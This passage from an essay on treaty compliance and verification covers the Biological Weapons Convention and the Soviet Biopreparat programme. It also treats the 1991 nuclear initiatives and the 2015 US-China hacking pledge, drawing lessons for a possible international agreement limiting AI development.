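Chayes and Chayes belong to what critics call the managerial school. They assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties, since states negotiate them at length and do not have to sign what does not suit them. When a state falls short, the cause is often an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that, according to a group of experts, could not do so without technical help. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer dispute procedures, practical assistance and more openness, and would keep coercion for egregious cases.

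Treaties can survive some violations, just as most communities tolerate drivers who go somewhat over the speed limit. How much noncompliance to tolerate is a political question, and in principle the tolerable level should be lower where countries' security depends on one another's compliance.

Downs and colleagues reply that good compliance may only mean that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsing is useless. Those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States are tempted to cheat on deep agreements, so these agreements need the threat of punishment, which is why scholars call this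 view the enforcement school.

SALT II, by their account, demanded little of either side. It let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build. This helps to explain an episode that Guzman and Meyer describe. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration had judged its checks inadequate. Yet President Reagan announced that the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years.

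The evidence does not clearly support either side. Downs and colleagues present good compliance as the managerial school's central finding, but Chayes and Chayes say nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they call their own view a background assumption. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF and START treaties made deep cuts without formal penalties. They hesitate to count the treaties as counterexamples because the Soviet political system that would otherwise have kept building weapons no longer existed when they wrote. Both treaties also had inspectors, so they do not show that deep agreements can work without checks.

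The two schools also disagree about why a rule on oil tankers worked. From 1954 an international maritime organisation limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but the rule had little success because authorities could not easily measure discharges at sea. In 1978 it began requiring new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that oil no longer mixed with the water they pumped out. Port authorities could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes explain the success by easy monitoring and a shift in political support. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Violations became both nearly certain to be detected and expensive, so the case doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that governments can sometimes replace a duty that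 is hard to check with one that inspectors can verify, as proposals to count AI chips try to do.

### Loose agreements as a beginning

The schools partly agree. Chayes and Chayes also think that governments settle for looser rules when they doubt that others will comply with strict ones. They think a loose agreement can lead to more serious work, and their main example is the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on research and policy. In 1987, as scientists came to agree about the damage, governments promised to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000. In 1990 they promised to end it by 2000.

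Downs and colleagues answer that most of the cuts in emissions came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified, and cite economists who think it mostly recorded what polluters were already prepared to do. They prefer the example of the Mediterranean, where governments agreed on an anti-pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. Chayes and Chayes also cite the Mediterranean treaties, but as an example of starting with general duties and adding specific ones, which was evidently not enough to clean up the sea.

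One difference may be that the governments in the ozone case came to want the stricter rule for their own reasons. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that new technology, prices, ideas and changes in domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A loose AI agreement could benefit from a similar change, for instance if an accident convinced both governments that a dangerous kind of model threatened its own makers. The agreement seems unlikely to produce such a change on its own, unless talks under it taught officials something new.

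*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why governments may reasonably choose soft agreements, which have vague terms, are not fully binding, or give outsiders little power to interpret and apply them. Soft agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and leave room to adjust when nobody yet knows which rules will work. Room to adjust is useful for AI because a limit on computing power may be out of date within a few years.

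A soft agreement can still be checked, though. Two governments could let inspectors check a promise that is not legally binding, and the Moscow Treaty was legally binding but had no checks of its own. Governments that are unsure which rules will work have a reason to keep the rules flexible, but not to give up inspections that would show them how the rules are working.

Starting with non-binding rules carries a further risk. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules often work against each other, though scholars usually treat them as alternatives or complements. A government that opposed a proposed limit on AI training could claim that an existing dialogue already dealt with the matter.

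## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its 189 member states to make or keep germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. It is otherwise strict: it is legally binding, covers a whole class of weapons, and has no expiry date. The R Street Institute cites it as a warning against AI limits, because the Soviet Union signed it while expanding the largest germ weapons programme ever known.

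### How the treaty came to have no checks

Governments first restricted germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of biological and chemical weapons but not their manufacture. Several countries reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use the weapons first. The Soviet Union worked on germ weapons from the 1920s and the United States from 1943. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme, which cost about $300 million a year, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

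A year earlier, Britain had proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons for later. Nixon's decision increased support for the idea, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection to separating the two. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

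Earlier drafts contained limited provisions for dealing with suspected breaches, but the negotiators removed them. Some countries tried to restore them at the UN General Assembly in 1971, and Sweden led another attempt in 1980, but both failed. Cold War politics explains much of this, since Moscow was refusing foreign inspectors for nuclear missiles too. But some people also believed that checks were unnecessary, and that this treaty would be hard to verify anyway. A government that had just scrapped its own germ weapons may have found it easy to assume that other countries would not want them much either.

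The wording of the ban made checking harder still. Article I prohibits germs and toxins unless their type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. It also prohibits weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers germs that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. But inspectors who find a steel tank full of bacteria cannot tell by looking whether it is for a vaccine or a bomb. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

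The Convention's negotiators banned exactly what they wanted to ban, knowing that nobody could count it. The SALT negotiators instead limited what satellites could find.

### What a suspicious member can do

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. Members agreed on procedures for this in 1986 and have held two formal consultative meetings. Cuba called the first in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying plane had released a crop-eating insect over the island. Of the twelve states that filed reports on the evidence, nine found that it did not support Cuba's claim, while China and Vietnam called it inconclusive. Russia called the second meeting in 2022 over alleged American weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a story that others had already debunked.

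Under Article VI, a member can complain to the UN Security Council and ask for an investigation. Members are generally unwilling to do so, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about Ukraine.

Members added a third instrument in 1986. Each state is supposed to send the others an annual report on its research laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, efforts to promote the results of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. These reports are confidence-building measures, steps that reduce suspicion without limiting what anyone can do. They are politically rather than legally binding, and the Convention has no procedure for checking them. Only slightly more than half of the members take part, so around ninety states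 report nothing in a typical year.

A missing report is weak evidence of a country's intentions, since many governments that do not report probably lack the staff. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which a negotiating body of the Convention's members discussed, proposes training courses for states that have trouble filling in the forms. According to the draft, the Convention's secretariat has three permanent employees and a fourth whose post runs only until 2027. The draft would increase the staff to seven.

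### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the treaty's official depositaries. Around the time of the signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons work. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed such weapons. In April 1974, two years after the signing and eleven months before the treaty entered into force, the administration that ran the Soviet microbiological industry created the agency Biopreparat.

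On paper, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that developed and made medical products. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in five main military research institutes, three pilot plants, five production plants and several design offices. The whole Soviet programme, including the army's own laboratories, employed up to 65,000 people in several hundred facilities. Its scientists turned smallpox, plague, anthrax, tularemia, glanders, influenza and Marburg fever into weapons. They also engineered bacteria to resist many antibiotics, so that the usual treatment would fail. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in a ten-month cycle.

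The factories could make either civilian products or weapons. The Soviet government built those at Berdsk and Omutninsk in the late 1950s to make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and switch to germ weapons in a war. Even daily satellite photographs of such a plant could not reveal a breach. Much of the civilian work that served as cover was also real. By 1988 Biopreparat had about forty facilities in fifteen cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Its first deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov, was dealing with Western drug companies.

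### The leak and the defectors

Western governments had an early warning in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed between 65 and 100 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and for years denied any connection with weapons. Investigators eventually concluded that an accident at a nearby military laboratory had released a cloud of anthrax, and Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted that "our military developments were the cause".

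The outbreak gave strong grounds for suspicion only four years after the treaty took effect, but the Convention offered little help in pursuing it. No government took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. Soviet officials continued to blame meat, and the treaty gave no foreign doctor or inspector the right to examine the laboratory.

People who left the secret programme exposed it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and US President George H. W. Bush confronted Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to admit outside inspectors. In 1991 the inspectors toured four sites, where their hosts denied everything. The production tanks were clean and sterile, and the laboratories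 had been stripped of equipment. Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

The first defection came fourteen and a half years after the treaty entered into force. Biopreparat's managers made the secret easier for tens of thousands of people to keep by telling each group of scientists only what it needed to know. The delay is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a breach of an AI agreement in time, because a forbidden training run could be over within months.

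The 1991 visits also complicate the sceptics' case for inspectors. Foreign experts who knew roughly what to look for got inside the right buildings and still went home without proof. If the Convention had provided for visits from the beginning, Biopreparat would presumably have prepared for them. But the visits did supply some evidence, because a vaccine institute has no obvious reason to empty its laboratories before guests arrive. The Mershon Center researchers would have counted such evasiveness against the host. Frequent visits at short notice would also have forced the plants to keep hiding their work, which is expensive for an organisation producing on the scale of Stepnogorsk.

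In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement. Russia declared that it had eliminated the Soviet programme it had inherited, and all three countries promised to comply fully with the Convention and arranged visits to one another's sites. David Kelly, a British biological warfare expert who took part, called the agreement "a significant achievement" because it produced evidence that the Soviet Union had been breaking the Convention from 1975 to 1991. He also thought it had "failed dramatically", because Russia never fully accounted for the Soviet programme or for the work it had continued. In 2021 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

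### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the Convention began looking for ways to check compliance before the Soviet story was fully known. In 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to examine the scientific and technical side of verification. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and considered 21 possible measures. These included on-site measures, such as inspecting a facility, and measures that could be done from a distance, such as reading a country's scientific publications for signs that research had stopped appearing or changed direction.

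In 1994 the members started negotiating a legally binding protocol, and their negotiators met 24 times between 1995 and 2001. They were designing an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared biological facilities and could also investigate suspicious ones. They could not agree on how much inspectors should see, or on whether members should keep their controls on exporting biological equipment to one another. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page draft to try to settle the disputes. That July the administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft and the approach behind it, and the talks collapsed.

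The administration's reasons were that the protocol would not improve compliance and that it would harm American security and commercial interests. Soviet behaviour in 1991 lends some support to the claim about compliance. A cheater can clean up a declared site or build an undeclared one, and inspectors who find nothing may make the cheater look more trustworthy than it is.

But by the older "adequate" standard, the protocol needed only to make large-scale cheating risky enough to deter it. Iraq offers some evidence that persistent inspection helps. It signed the Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Iraq then obstructed and deceived UN inspectors, who had unusually strong powers, for four years before admitting in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme that produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, among other agents. But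 no ordinary treaty would give inspectors the backing of a defeated country's ceasefire terms.

The second reason has more weight. On 4 September 2001, about six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* described three secret American projects on biological weapons. One of them, Clear Vision, aimed to build a working germ cluster bomb to study the threat. The government called all three projects defensive. Several international lawyers argued that the Convention bans such munitions whatever their purpose, and that the United States should have mentioned the projects in its annual reports. Whether or not the projects influenced the decision in July, they gave the government something to lose from foreign visitors. They also show how an honest country's biodefence can look like a violation from outside. Many analysts, including Matthew Meselson and Amy Smithson, criticised the American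 rejection because Washington was warning the world about Iraqi germ weapons at the same time.

### The negotiations of 2022 to 2026

For two decades afterwards, some members asked to reopen the talks and others refused. In December 2022 the Convention's five-yearly review conference set up a working group on strengthening it, with compliance and verification as one of seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February 2026.

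Its October 2025 draft contained no system of checks, but recommended creating another working group to develop measures "aimed at building confidence in compliance, and detecting and deterring non-compliance". That group would look at on-site and off-site checks, compulsory declarations and investigations of alleged breaches, and consider whether the Convention needs an organisation of its own. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, sixty years after governments signed the treaty.

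The members have since revised the text many times. Richard Guthrie, who reports daily from the negotiations, covered the August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates were still considering a new group on verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss and whether anything it produced could bind them. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". By the last day, a compromise that borrowed language from Article I had settled most of the disputed points on what the group would cover. Russia and Iran had objected to the wider draft in earlier sessions. The secretariat circulated the seventh revision on 27 August.

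By its count, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the report, formally or informally. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining words include the most important ones, such as whether later bodies must decide "by consensus". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last meeting, the chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, compared the task to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. States also agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would accept the whole report, and they can withdraw their agreement if they do not.

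The group will have five working days to finish at its tenth session, in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and that members would be back where they stood in 2021. Guthrie expects that many governments would then refuse to spend four more years on talks.

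### An American proposal to verify the ban with AI

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists, since the United States had resisted binding verification for decades. Fluegel writes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He advised the other members to worry less about the technical details and use the American interest while it lasted, but noted on 4 December that no further action had followed.

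Eleven days later Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), claimed that AI and other technologies could help with verification, and listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. CBW Events (2025) thought DiNanno's presence showed high-level attention but found many aspects unresolved. The Trench was harsher in *A very thin gruel indeed*. It had expected a concept note, a working paper or at least an official explaining the thinking before the December meetings. The annual meeting of members lasted only that one day, because Russia had blocked its agenda.

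Fluegel suggests AI could scan public information for hints of a secret programme. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could improve how members collect, compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. AI might detect, for example, that a group of virologists had stopped publishing, or that a country's reported vaccine output did not fit the equipment it had bought.

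Such a program would still depend on published data, and the states most worth checking publish the least. It would also struggle to establish purpose, since no pattern in purchase orders shows what a buyer intends to do with a fermenter. It is hard to imagine Russia or the United States accepting an accusation based on the other's software. Eleven months after Trump's speech, the American delegation expressed doubts about "legally-binding" measures, which suggests that his offer has not made the United States much more willing to accept obligations itself.

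AI may be making the ban harder to enforce. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The Convention covers such viruses if somebody makes them for a weapon, but its four employees are unlikely to be the first to find out.

### Whether the norm held anyone back

The best evidence for the Convention's defenders is that germ weapons have not spread in the way many people feared. No government today admits to having or wanting them, and none claims that using them in war is legitimate. Only eight states remain outside the Convention, and four of those have signed but not ratified it. Guthrie concedes that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification but credits it with "a major part" in this success.

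It is hard to know how large that part was. Nixon gave up the American weapons before there was a treaty, which suggests that at least one great power had little use for them. Other countries may have gone without them for similar reasons, because germs are slow, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Downs and colleagues would say that such states joined a treaty that required little of them. On that view, few countries have germ arsenals more because the weapons are of little use than because of the ban.

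The number of known programmes is also a poor guide to how many there have been. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet programme because two people defected, and of the Iraqi one because Iraq lost a war. If outsiders eventually discover half of all secret programmes, two known ones would imply about two more, and if they discover one in five, about eight more. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the absence of evidence for other programmes is only weak support for the defenders.

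They argue that the stigma forced even the Soviet Union to hide its work, which made the weapons more expensive to develop and harder to use as a threat. This is partly right, since a state gains little deterrence from weapons it denies having. But the Soviet government had already hidden weapons capacity inside civilian plants in the 1950s, well before the Convention, and armies keep plenty of legal programmes secret. The stigma therefore explains the elaborate cover after 1974 better than it explains the secrecy as a whole.

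Russia's admissions in 1992 are better evidence of the norm's influence. Yeltsin could have kept blaming bad meat, but he acknowledged a military accident and signed a statement reaffirming the ban. The treaty had earlier allowed Thatcher and Bush to press Gorbachev over a promise his country had made, rather than over a weapon they disliked. The norm was not the only influence, since the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and Russia needed Western goodwill. The admission was also incomplete, as Kelly found when he tried to follow it up.

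The norm may also be weakening. In February 2026 the foreign ministers of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the body of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024, contained traces of epibatidine, a frog toxin. They said that Moscow had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, a British government speech to the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, calls Russian use of the toxin highly likely. Alastair Hay, a British toxicologist, said that if so, Russia had broken both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. Poisoning one man is on a much smaller scale than stockpiling anthrax, but it would mean that a member had used a banned toxin without much fear of the consequences.

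### What the West gave up

The United States gave up no weapons by joining, because it had already renounced them. American officials still emphasise this. Scoop's *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention* carries a US statement that the country acted unilaterally in 1969, "before the BWC was negotiated". The treaty added a legal barrier to reversing that decision. The barrier would have constrained Washington if it had wanted to answer Soviet germ weapons with its own, but when Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme, Bush pressed Gorbachev to open it up and kept the United States in the Convention.

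Article I of the treaty also allows vaccines, protective equipment and the research behind them, so an honest member could prepare for an attack by a dishonest one. The West could have lost more through the lulling effect, if officials neglected vaccines or intelligence because the Soviet Union had joined. Any such neglect would be hard to separate from the effects of Nixon's earlier decision to close the American offensive programme, which presumably reduced interest in the subject.

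A charge that is harder to answer is that the treaty made cheating more attractive, because a country gains more from a weapon when no other country has it. Soviet leaders did expand their programme as others were renouncing theirs. But the United States had already created most of that advantage in 1969, when it gave up its biological weapons unilaterally. Without the Convention, Moscow would probably have kept its programme, which was already some forty years old, and would have broken no promise by doing so.

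In the earlier break-even example, the honest party needed to be 60 percent confident that its rival would comply. If it loses only 1 instead of 30 when cheated, and still gains 20 from mutual compliance, it needs only about 5 percent confidence, because 1/(1 + 20) is about 0.05. An unverified ban is therefore worthwhile for a country that has already decided not to build the weapon, even if it deeply distrusts the other side.

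The American-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons fits this description fairly well, since neither government seems to want a computer to launch its missiles. A limit on training powerful AI models does not fit it, because both governments are trying to build such models and would be giving up something they value. The Soviet case also shows the risk of judging a rival by one's own preferences. Nixon had decided that the United States could do without germ weapons, and within five years Moscow had created an agency that would employ more than 30,000 people to develop them.

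## Two pledges between rivals: nuclear withdrawals in 1991 and commercial hacking in 2015

In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced, eight days apart, that they would withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons. Neither signed anything, unlike the governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Neither pledge was legally binding or gave anyone a right to inspect. The United States and Russia appear to have carried out most of the nuclear cuts, though nobody outside Russia can confirm all of them. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking promise.

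### What the presidents announced in 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and depth bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, President George H. W. Bush began the initiatives on 27 September 1991 by announcing that the United States would bring home all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy them, along with those already stored there. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances", which implicitly left it free to put them back in a crisis.

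Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. He would move the tactical nuclear weapons of surface ships, multipurpose submarines and land-based naval aircraft into central storage. He would also remove the nuclear warheads from air-defence missiles, store them and destroy some of them.

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, whose country had inherited the Soviet arsenal, repeated these promises and made some more specific. Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its airborne tactical weapons. Yeltsin offered to put the other half of the airborne weapons into storage if the United States did something similar.

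Bush acted this way because he feared that the Kremlin would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet state collapsed. A treaty would have taken too long. The two countries signed START, their treaty on long-range weapons, in July 1991 after nine years of interrupted talks, and it did not take effect until the end of 1994. The Soviet Union dissolved less than twelve weeks after Gorbachev's announcement. Negotiators would also have needed a way to count warheads small enough to fire from a howitzer.

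A president can order such cuts without legislative approval. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (2018), Sokov and Potter recommended keeping this option in mind, as they expected any new treaty talks to meet strong resistance, especially in the United States. A later president could reverse such an order just as easily, at least until the weapons have been dismantled.

### What happened to the weapons

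The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991. It finished the promised withdrawals in 1992 and the promised destruction of weapons in 2003. It scrapped about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and all its nuclear depth bombs. By the mid-1990s it had fewer than 1,000 tactical warheads left.

Soviet tactical weapons are harder to count. Estimates of the arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 weapons to nearly 21,700, a gap of about twice the number that the United States had abroad. Moscow never declared how many weapons it started with, so outsiders could not have checked a promise to destroy half of them even by counting what remained.

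Part of the withdrawal had outside witnesses. In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all the tactical nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992, and did so. By then they were independent states and had their own reasons to notice if Russian officers had left warheads behind.

Russia has released little information about the rest. In May 2005 it announced that all its tactical nuclear weapons were in central storage on its own territory. Two years later Colonel-General Vladimir Verkhovtsev said that Russia had cut these weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on the navy's nuclear submarines. Those cuts are close to what Yeltsin had promised, and the missile defence cut is larger. On the ground forces, however, the general said only that Russia had "committed itself to removing" the weapons,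 which could mean moving them to central storage, whereas Gorbachev had promised to eliminate them.

In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly how far it had got in eliminating its nuclear artillery shells, air-defence warheads, mines and naval aviation weapons. The department did not claim to have found any of these weapons, and it did not repeat the concern in its 2017 compliance report. By then the Arms Control Association put Russia's remaining tactical arsenal at about 1,850 weapons, between 85 and 91 percent fewer than in 1991, depending on which estimate of the 1991 arsenal is right. Russia would probably have scrapped many of the eliminated weapons anyway as they aged.

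### Why both sides carried out most of it

Each government had its own reasons to want most of these cuts. By 1991 Germany had reunited and the Eastern bloc had broken up, so an American nuclear shell fired from western Germany would have landed in another part of the same country or in a neighbour that was no longer an enemy. The Soviet leadership saw a danger in having nuclear mines and shells scattered across republics that were about to become independent, and the obvious remedy was to collect them in guarded depots in Russia. The American announcement made it easier for Gorbachev to order this, because he could present the withdrawal as an exchange.

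Neither side gave up the weapons it still valued. The United States kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe and still had 150 to 200 of them in five countries there in 2016. Russia kept part of its stock for ships, aircraft and air defence. Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by how far it makes states depart from their own plans, so they would call this a shallow agreement. That is probably too harsh, because the cuts were deep, and without Bush's speech Moscow might have secured its weapons without promising to destroy any. But the initiatives worked because the two governments' interests already aligned.

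The 1991 pledges did not lead to anything stricter. In March 1997 the United States and Russia agreed to explore further measures on tactical nuclear weapons, but no agreement followed. In 2005 Russia said it would hold new talks only if the American bombs were removed from Europe, while the United States insisted that all NATO members would have to decide on their removal. Since the early 1990s the two countries have not agreed to further cuts in these weapons or to exchange information about them.

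### The pledge on hacking

The pledge on commercial hacking was of a different kind, because at least one of the governments had been doing what it promised not to do. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American network security company FireEye, recounts the events that led up to the pledge. In February 2013 the company published evidence that a Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, had been stealing from foreign companies for years. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals.

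Xi arrived in Washington that September. At their joint news conference, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi said the same in similar words. Neither admitted that his government had done it, as Obama said the United States did not engage in such spying and Xi said China strongly opposed it.

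The wording left room for evasion. It did not cover spying for military or political purposes, so it allowed a government to steal an aircraft design for its air force but not to pass the design on to a commercial manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the text depended on the "intent" behind the theft, much as the ban on germ weapons depends on why somebody grows a microbe. The word "knowingly" also protected a government that could plausibly blame private criminals. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama replied that he could not guarantee every American's either.

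Under the other parts of the deal, which Rennack and Theohary list in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, each government would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious hacking. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered these requests. A government that suspected a violation could present its evidence at the meetings, but they gave it no way to collect any. Obama kept the sanctions in reserve and told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

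### What FireEye counted

FireEye tried to answer that question nine months later. It reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. It counted network compromises, meaning cases in which hackers had entered a victim's network from outside, using its own investigations, the client networks it monitored and data from its security products. It found 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

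Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye's monthly count of "active" compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. An intrusion that lasted half a year probably counts in each of those months. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) adds that FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge, compared with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups it had tracked in 2013. That comparison may exaggerate the fall, because the groups tracked in 2013 were not necessarily all breaking into Western companies.

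Much of the decline came before the pledge. Between April 2014 and July 2015 the count fell by at least two a month. At that rate it would have been a little under 20 in May 2016 instead of under five. The decline therefore sped up, as one would expect if the pledge had some effect. But FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that somebody may have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the trip.

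The count is also least reliable for its last few months, because investigators often find an intrusion long after it begins. One intrusion on FireEye's list ran from August 2015 to March 2016. The count omits any break-in that FireEye's clients had not noticed by June 2016. The company also could not see hackers who had learned to hide better, or victims who were not its customers.

But FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016) reported that the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because attacks had become smaller and shorter and clients needed less help with them.

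The count is only an indirect measure of breaches of the pledge. FireEye attributed intrusions to Chinese groups from clues such as the language settings in the hackers' software and the hours they worked. It doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups, since some were probably contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals. It described ten cases that continued or began after the pledge, but did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them. In two cases the hackers had packed files ready to take. One set dealt with navigation software and the other with technology used in American military projects, so even a completed theft might have been spying that the pledge permitted. FireEye acknowledged that in such cases it could not tell permitted from prohibited spying without knowing what became of the data.

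### Why the hacking fell

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye gave more weight to causes other than the pledge.

Public exposure alone does not seem to have been enough. FireEye named Unit 61398 in February 2013, and fourteen months later its count was still above 70. The timing fits the indictments better, since the Justice Department charged the five officers on 19 May 2014 and the decline began in the middle of that year. The officers were unlikely ever to stand trial, but the charges showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers.

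The threat of sanctions could explain why the fall in hacking sped up in the summer of 2015. Its effect is almost impossible to separate from the pledge's, because Washington got the pledge in return for holding off on sanctions. The Hill's *NSA official* describes the Obama administration as having reached the agreement instead of imposing them.

Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and centralising its hacking units. His anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for their own ends, which would include stealing designs for a friendly company. On this account, China stopped much of the theft because its leaders wanted those hackers to work on military and political targets. Some evidence supports this. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters that a hacking group known as Mirage had apparently stopped a series of attacks on American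 energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

But FireEye did not see the coordinated change across groups that one would expect if Beijing had given a single order. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years. That seems right, but the changes might not have gone as far without Xi's public promise, which gave Chinese officials a reason to treat further theft as disobedience.

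### The theft resumes

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, was asked whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," he said, according to Reuters. He also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, and that whether China had met the agreement was not a black-and-white question. According to Bloomberg, he said Chinese behaviour had eroded over the previous year, which dates the revival to late 2017 or 2018. The hackers were based in China and, in some cases, were the Chinese government.

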